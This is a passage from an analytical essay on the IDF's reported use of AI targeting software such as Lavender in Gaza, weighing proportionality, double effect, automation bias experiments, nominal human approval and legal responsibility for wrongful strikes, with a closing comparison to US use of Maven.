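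Proportionality does require an estimate, but the estimate only protects people if someone compares it with the military advantage and looks for a less harmful way to attack. Abraham's sources said that the choice of an unguided bomb was already settled for junior operatives, and C. said that the only remaining question was whether the collateral damage allowed an attack on the building.

Zlochin also repeats the IDF's argument that intelligence officers see only the early stages of targeting, and adds that the IDF deployed around 100 military lawyers within hours of the October 7 attacks to review proposed strikes. These points are a good reason not to treat every estimate in the testimony as a final decision. They are weaker against the Times's reporting, because its sources included more than 25 people who had helped vet, approve or strike targets.

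### How errors carry over

The advantage that an attacker can expect from a strike depends on the chance that it will succeed:

*expected advantage* = *V* × *p* × *q*

Here *V* is the value of killing the operative, *p* is the chance that the target is an operative, and *q* is the chance that he is there when the bomb lands, though the bystanders die either way.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a military carries out 1,000 strikes and each kills five bystanders. It has identified 90 percent of the targets correctly, and 80 percent of the targets are at home. The strikes kill 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 720 operatives and 5,000 bystanders. That is about seven bystanders per operative, so an officer who assumed that each strike traded five civilians for one operative would underestimate the ratio. If the misidentified men are equally likely to be at home, the strikes also kill 80 of them, which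 brings the civilian dead to 5,080.

The ratio of bystanders to operatives killed would stay within five to one only if strikes killed an average of no more than 3.6 bystanders each. If every strike killed 20, the limit that some sources describe, the ratio would be about 28 to one.

Targets were not always present when the air force struck. In November 2023, according to Kingsley, it tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked his location. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

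The number of bystanders is uncertain too. Officers routinely relied on a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone activity to estimate how many residents had left each one. They then assumed a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighborhood. That assumption fails when displaced relatives crowd into one house. On November 16, 2023, the IDF struck what it said was a tunnel and hit the Malaka family's house in Zeitoun, a largely empty part of Gaza City. The model would have estimated only a few occupants. Two surviving brothers said 52 people were inside and at least 42 died.

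A limit on civilian deaths makes this kind of error worse, even when the model is accurate on average. Suppose 1,000 houses each contain eight civilians, and a model predicts four in half of them and twelve in the other half. Under a limit of five, officers bomb only the 500 houses where the estimate is too low. Each strike meets the limit according to the estimate, but kills eight civilians.

Counting the dead after strikes would reveal the problem, but eleven officers told the Times that the military rarely tried to do this. The IDF says that it assesses the results of its strikes and that these assessments have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

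### Bombing family homes

Many people believe that it is worse to kill civilians deliberately than to kill them as a side effect. The doctrine of double effect makes this precise by permitting someone to cause a harm that would be wrong to intend, provided that the harm is neither the goal nor a means to it, and that the good achieved is important enough. On this view, a pilot may sometimes bomb an arms factory knowing that the people next door will die, but may not kill the same people to break the enemy's morale.

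By one test, the deaths of families in Gaza were a side effect if the strikes would have served their purpose equally well with the families away. A strike meant to kill an operative would have. Officers used Where's Daddy? to find the man at home because that was easy, and the deaths of his children did not help them kill him. RUSI concludes that most of the civilian harm from air strikes was "intentional and accounted for", and one of +972's sources said that "everything is intentional". In the terms of double effect, both describe harm that the attackers foresaw and accepted but did not aim at.

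If commanders wanted families to die so that other civilians would be afraid, the deaths were a means, and double effect condemns them outright. In +972 Magazine's podcast interview *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham connects the choice to bomb homes to a doctrine of shocking the population with the quantity of bombing. The testimony supports this motive more strongly for the high-rises that sources called power targets than for homes, where it is mostly an inference. D. saw "an element of revenge" in the policy, but stressed that nobody had explicitly told the officers that revenge was the goal.

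Walzer thinks the ordinary doctrine is too permissive, since an attacker can easily aim at the soldier and not care about anyone else. He adds that attackers must also try to reduce the harm they foresee, and accept some risk to themselves in doing so. One of his examples is the Free French pilots who bombed targets in occupied France from low altitude, which made their bombing more accurate but put them in more danger. Walzer does not require soldiers to take so much risk that they could not fight at all.

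Israel has accepted civilian deaths like these before. In 2002 a bomb killed Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's armed wing, along with his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. Precautions in two later strikes let dangerous men survive. In 2003, when several Hamas leaders met in a residential building, the air force used a quarter-ton bomb to spare the people living there, and the leaders escaped. In 2014 the IDF gave repeated warnings before it struck the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, and everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On October 10, 2023, the IDF killed him without warning in a relative's house, together with 20 members of his family.

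A. said that the IDF bombed junior operatives at home "as a first option", although it could at least sometimes have waited until they were away from their families. A defender can answer that waiting would have let many of them disappear into tunnels and fight Israeli soldiers from there. In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), the philosopher Asa Kasher and the general Amos Yadlin argued that a state's duty to protect its own soldiers takes priority over its duty to spare foreign civilians in territory it does not control. Avishai Margalit and Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers should take the same care around enemy civilians as they would around their own.

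On either view, the reported use of unguided bombs on junior operatives to save expensive guided ones is hard to justify. Saving munitions can be a real military need, and E. mentioned the fear of a second war, with Hezbollah in Lebanon. But if killing a junior operative does not justify using a guided bomb, it is very hard to see how it could justify killing 15 or 20 civilians.

### Hamas's use of civilian areas

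Hazut (2026) argues in *‘NAZA’ puts the IDF on trial over Gaza* that any serious judgment must also consider Hamas's human-shield strategy and its 800 kilometers of tunnels. The critics' own sources partly agree. They told Abraham that Hamas deliberately runs tunnels under hospitals and schools, and that many Israeli strikes kill civilians as a result.

Hamas wrongs the civilians it puts in danger and shares the blame for their deaths. This does not reduce what the attacker owes them, since someone whom Hamas uses as a shield has done nothing to lose the right to life. Legally, too, one side's use of shields does not release the other from its obligations. Hamas's conduct still matters because it removes alternatives. If a brigade commander stays in a tunnel under an apartment block, the IDF may be unable to strike him without killing residents. It would also be perverse if an armed group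 could make itself immune by never leaving civilian areas.

The human-shields argument is much stronger for commanders and tunnels than for junior operatives asleep at home. The sources said that most of the targeted houses had no military activity. One of them compared the practice to Palestinian militants bombing soldiers' family homes when the soldiers go back for the weekend. On Walzer's view, which gives soldiers on both sides the same rights, the comparison is fair, and few Israelis would accept that their soldiers were using their families as shields. McMahan can deny that the fighters have equal rights, but the children in both houses have the same claim not to be killed. A defender can still say that Hamas's fighters have few barracks where they could be attacked away from civilians. This supports tolerating some civilian deaths, but it does not show that 20 is the right number for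 a junior operative.

### One strike or thousands

In the +972 Magazine essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that judging strikes one at a time hides their combined effect, so lawyers and officers could approve each one while the strikes together destroyed a society. The essay cites a UN satellite analysis which found that about 78 percent of Gaza's buildings had been damaged or destroyed by July 2025. A Turkish summary of the essay, Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), adds the claim that the IDF recorded every marked person it killed as a terrorist. If so, misidentifications would not appear in its records.

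Ben Daniel's argument is open to an arithmetical objection. If each of 10,000 strikes does more good than harm, and their effects simply add up, then the campaign also does more good than harm. A critic has to show either that some strikes were excessive or that the effects do not simply add up.

Both seem plausible. "Excessive" is a vague standard, and an officer who resolves every close case in favor of attacking will make many small errors in the same direction. Each strike can also do more harm as the strikes accumulate. The first family to lose its home can move in with neighbors and use a working hospital, but the ten-thousandth may have neither. The military advantage may shrink as well, if bereaved relatives join Hamas, as B. feared. Aggregation can also help the IDF's case, because destroying most of a battalion may bring a greater advantage than the sum of the advantages from killing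 each member, since the survivors can no longer fight as a unit.

Abraham says he sometimes puts the total to his sources. With 40,000 suspected militants, each with a home, and up to 20 permitted deaths in each home, the policy would allow 800,000 deaths, more than a third of Gaza's population. Nothing close to this happened. But unless defeating Hamas could justify 800,000 civilian deaths, a limit of 20 cannot be proportionate for every junior operative. The best defense is again that 20 was a ceiling officers were not supposed to reach each time. That defense depends on officers having judged whether strikes within the limit were proportionate.

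The law focuses on individual attacks, though several parties to its main treaty have declared that the military advantage should be assessed for an attack as a whole. A commander who relies on this to count a strike's contribution to a wider operation should also count the operation's civilian dead. The IDF briefly had a similar rule. On October 8 it capped the number of civilians its strikes could endanger at a combined 500 a day, and it removed the cap two days later. Officials told the Times that the cap was a precaution, but Michael Schmitt warned that officers could have read it as a quota. The rule still shows that a military can track expected civilian deaths across strikes.

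Rott and Zlochin defend the process for deciding on a single strike. If planners did choose the weapon, angle and timing of each strike to spare civilians, the total number of civilian deaths could still be terrible because of a large number of legitimate targets and the way Hamas fights. The total alone does not prove that any particular strike was wrong, but it gives outsiders a reason to ask for the records of the individual assessments.

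### Policy and software

Some critics of Israel think the attention to AI is misplaced. Jacobin's *Israel's War Crimes in Gaza Show the Real Danger of AI* (2024) describes AI as a tool for atrocities that are "100% man-made". RUSI points out that the IDF has precision weapons and dense surveillance, so it could choose how much destruction to cause. Israel also bombed family homes before it used Lavender in this war. In 2014, such bombings killed 606 Palestinians, about a quarter of that war's civilian dead. People set the limit of 20 civilian deaths. IEMed attributes the high tolerance for civilian deaths to the long dehumanization of Palestinians, a bias that any software the IDF built would inherit.

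Ben Daniel agrees that the intention came first. According to an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, the chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. Ben Daniel thinks AI mattered because it supplied the additional targets.

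The number of civilians killed in a campaign depends on the number of strikes and the average number of civilians each one kills. Software that finds targets mainly increases the number of strikes. A looser limit on civilian deaths per strike increases both, because it allows deadlier strikes and makes more houses eligible. Lavender could still have marked 37,000 people if the limit had been zero, but officers could have bombed very few of them at home with their families. Without the software, analysts working under a limit of 20 would have run out of names much sooner. Abraham's sources said that the fixed limit itself sped up the production of targets, because officers didn't have to spend time weighing each case.

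## Human approval, automation bias and responsibility

The IDF usually responds to its critics that a person approves every target. This answers the criticism only if that person makes a real decision. According to Abraham's sources, the officers who approved strikes on suspected junior operatives had very little left to decide, because Lavender had supplied the name and commanders had set the casualty limit.

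### What approval has to include

An officer can authorize a strike without judging whether the target is legitimate. A useful test is whether the officer would have refused if the evidence about the target had been different. To pass it, an officer needs access to the reasons for the recommendation, enough time to consider them, the competence to judge them and a real power to refuse.

The sources say each check took about 20 seconds. In a passage quoted by the American news site Common Dreams, B., the senior officer, told Abraham that officers at first made sure the machine had not made a mistake, but later checked only that the target was a man. B. did dozens of these checks a day, apparently by listening to a voice, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A voice can reveal that a man has given his phone to his wife, but not that he has given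 it to his brother or son, which B. considered the most common kind of mistake.

Officers did not have to examine the evidence behind a recommendation, though they may have had some way to do so. Someone who approves a target without looking at the evidence cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

Twenty seconds is plainly too short to review a file, but the short check looks more like a choice about how to use officers' time than the most they could manage. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, whereas an officer with a ten-hour shift could spend ten minutes on each of the same 60 men. At ten minutes per person, 100 analysts could have reviewed all 37,000 people Lavender marked at its peak in about 62 hours each. B. presumably had other work, and even ten minutes is much less than the old procedure took.

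Officers needed no intelligence training to tell a man's voice from a woman's, so the check made no use of whatever competence they had. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published by a US defense studies center, Filler argues that commanders should know the limits of a system's training data, its blind spots and the ways it fails, and that a commander who cannot explain when and why it is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it. Some of Abraham's sources knew a good deal about how Lavender failed, but this knowledge could have protected people only if officers had used it to look for those failures.

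There is least evidence about officers' power to refuse a mark. They were supposed to treat it almost as an order, but without the IDF's figures on overrides, outsiders do not know whether refusals were rare or what happened to officers who refused.

If this account is accurate, B. decided only whether the marked person was male. Whoever authorized the wholesale use of Lavender had already decided that officers could attack the marked men. Opinio Juris asks whether anyone did second-line analysis and vetting before a target reached the team that handled the strike. If someone did, B.'s 20-second check may have been a harmless first screening. But B. says only the collateral damage check came after his own, so there seems to have been no second analyst where he worked, though other units may have had one.

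### A standard that commanders accepted

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, think the early reports that officers had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite Elizabeth Dwoskin's December 2024 account in The Washington Post. On their reading, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

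The Post's account is evidence against the claim that hurried operators could not keep up with a machine, but it is compatible with most of what Abraham's sources said. Officers may have spent only 20 seconds on each man because commanders had accepted the error rate and saw no need for longer checks. If so, the Post's account mainly changes who appears to have made the decision.

Defenders can say that militaries often make such decisions in advance. Filler argues that people exercise control mostly before a system runs, by testing it, limiting what it may do and authorizing its use. This works well for a ship's missile defenses, because no one has time to consider each incoming missile and a missile cannot be wronged. It works less well for attacks on people in their homes. A commander can decide in advance how much evidence is enough to attack a man, but someone still has to check whether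 the evidence about a particular man meets that standard.

### What the experiments show

Many critics attribute the short checks to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. Kahn and colleagues tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. They compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

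Cadets switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These are percentages of all such rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, about 8 percent of cadets' answers and 18 percent of the public's followed it, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task.

The paper reports that both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the same rounds. That figure probably includes people who already agreed with the AI, because the paper counts everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so otherwise participants would have rejected nearly all of its correct advice. The figure is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when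 it is right. Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's computer system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). The public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was well calibrated, which seems right. The result also means that trained officers depend on what their institution tells them about a system. Officers who heard that Lavender was 90 percent accurate had a reason to follow it, even if the check behind that number was poor.

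The cadets were in an easier position than the officers in Gaza. No lives were at stake, nobody was demanding more targets, and no superior had told them to trust the AI. They could also compare the advice with the picture in front of them.

An earlier drone simulation, published by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024, gave more alarming results. Participants had to remember whether people they had glimpsed were enemies, and then decide whether to fire. A robot gave them random advice, and when the advice contradicted their judgment, they changed their minds more than half the time. They could not look again, so officers who never open the raw intelligence are more like these participants than like the cadets.

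However, neither experiment explains much about officers who were following an order. Automation bias is a fault in a person's own judgment, and better training or a better interface might correct it. An officer ordered to adopt a system's output may correctly doubt it and still follow it. Kahn and colleagues note that when procedures call for personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior commanders.

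B.'s account could fit either explanation, since he said that officers made checks at first and "at some point" came to rely on the system. Automation bias is more likely if they stopped checking before the IDF approved wholesale use, but if they stopped afterwards, they were probably doing what their superiors wanted.

### Whether anyone is responsible

Suppose a strike kills a civil defense worker whom Lavender wrongly marked. Some philosophers think software can create a responsibility gap, a wrongful harm for which no person can fairly answer. Andreas Matthias (2004) and Robert Sparrow (2007) made this argument about autonomous machines, and it extends naturally to this case. Its premise is that people are responsible only for what they could control and foresee. The officer did not know why the system had marked this man, the commander relied on other people's tests, and the developers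 neither chose him nor could have predicted that the system would. On this argument, nobody is responsible for the worker's death, since software cannot bear responsibility either.

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, Simpson argues that a human in the loop does not necessarily solve the problem. Simpson imagines a ship's gun that must engage 1,000 incoming threats within five seconds while an operator holds down a button to approve the shots. She cannot judge any of them, and a navy that put her there to take the blame would be exploiting her. Simpson thinks responsibility then rests mainly with the people who authorized the system and regulate its use, though sometimes none of them is to blame, because a system can meet a demanding standard and still kill the wrong person. For autonomous weapons, Simpson's standard includes keeping the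 risk to civilians as low as is technologically feasible. The reported use of Lavender would fail a similar standard, because the IDF could have reduced the risk by checking more carefully.

Filler thinks that any gap in responsibility results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice, since a military can refuse to deploy a system until it is clear who is responsible for what. Filler holds developers responsible for foreseeable design flaws, operators for their judgments in context, commanders for authorizing the system and states for the rules that govern it. Filler compares the commander to a ship's captain, who loses her command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep.

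The captain example does not give Filler enough support, because a navy may have good reasons to remove her even if she did nothing wrong. Talbert and Wolfendale also mention a captain in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*. They distinguish having a responsibility, as a captain does for her ship, from being morally responsible, which means deserving praise or blame for one's conduct. An institution can always assign responsibilities, but whether anyone deserves blame for the civil defense worker's death depends on what people knew and could have done.

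On the sources' account, several people knew enough to foresee the kinds of mistakes Lavender would make, even if nobody could have predicted which men it would wrongly mark. Those who approved its wholesale use knew that about one mark in ten was wrong. Officers who lowered the threshold could expect the change to add weaker cases. Developers who put civil defense workers in the training data could have foreseen that the system would mark more of them. An operator is less to blame if superiors told him to adopt the marks, but the order does not fully excuse him if he knows what sort of mistakes he is letting through.

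### Honest mistakes

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo sets out and answers an argument by Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, that human warfare already has an accountability gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank is not a war criminal if he is wrong. Nor is a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller concludes that a gap created by autonomous weapons systems (AWS) matters only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

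Bo agrees that the gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. Part of it comes from how militaries divide the work. Bo quotes a description by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, in which the analyst feels that the commander forced an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander believes the information was good, and everyone can blame the intelligence. AI adds more people and steps. Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human errors with machine errors, because people and software now choose targets together. Another worry is that blame will fall on whoever is nearest. People kept blaming pilots for some aviation accidents even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

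Heller's comparison is still relevant to a military choosing between two ways of fighting, since fewer wrongful deaths would be a strong reason to use software even if nobody were held responsible for those that remained. But Heller's soldier believes that the vehicle is a tank, while an officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong believes only that each name is probably right. The commanders who approved the list were not mistaken about the risk.

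Talbert and Wolfendale make a similar point about American drones. In August 2021 a US strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and a Pentagon investigation called it an "honest mistake". Talbert and Wolfendale think few if any civilian deaths from US drone strikes deserve that description, because people who cause harm unwittingly are still to blame if they would have noticed the danger had they cared enough about those at risk. They also cite Neta Crawford's finding that civilian deaths rose and fell as the US military changed its rules and procedures, which suggests that commanders had considerable control over those numbers.

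Foreseeing an error does not by itself make someone to blame for it. A surgeon who performs an operation that kills one patient in 100 is not to blame for each death, but one who stopped reading patients' charts to save time would be. The reported check on junior operatives looks more like the second case, because officers knew that phones often changed hands but listened only for a man's voice. Commanders could have asked whether they would have accepted the same check if the men on the list had been Israelis.

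### Adapting command responsibility

Carelessness is usually not enough for a criminal conviction, because most war crimes require intent or knowledge. An officer who trusted a faulty recommendation may have intended only to kill a militant. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to adapt the doctrine of command responsibility. Under this doctrine, military leaders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove than intent.

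Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". A commander's duty to train troops would become a duty to test the software and correct its errors, and the duty to intervene would become a duty to monitor it and stop it when necessary. Any punishment would fall on people, not the software. Developers, procurement officers and operators could also count as commanders, because they too shape what the software does.

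They reject strict liability, which would allow convictions without proof of fault. They suggest that people who knowingly contribute to unlawful attacks be held liable as accessories. Their model is the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the International Criminal Court convicted in 2014 over an attack on a village. Katanga had supplied weapons to the attackers knowing what was likely to happen, though he did not carry out the killings himself.

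The analogy between software and a subordinate has a serious weakness. Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and software cannot form the intent that most war crimes require. Scharf and Bazzy also concede that it is hard to establish what a commander should have known about an opaque system.

Both difficulties are smaller for Lavender, because the officers who approved the targets were human subordinates and their superiors reportedly knew the error rate. A prosecutor may not need the idea of a digital subordinate, but would still have to prove that a particular strike was a crime, using records that the IDF holds.

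### Maven in the war against Iran

Other militaries now use similar software. In the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and other data to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, report that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take, and that such software helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. *Gaza war*, a 2024 article in The Conversation, cites Bloomberg's figure that an operator could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, each target gets 45 seconds instead of two minutes.

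Forty-five seconds might be enough to confirm that an image shows a missile launcher, especially if other analysts have already studied the site, but it is far too short to work out whether a man belongs to an armed group. The published figures on speed do not show whether US operators can see the evidence and refuse a recommendation. If they cannot do both, the criticism of nominal approval applies to the United States as well.
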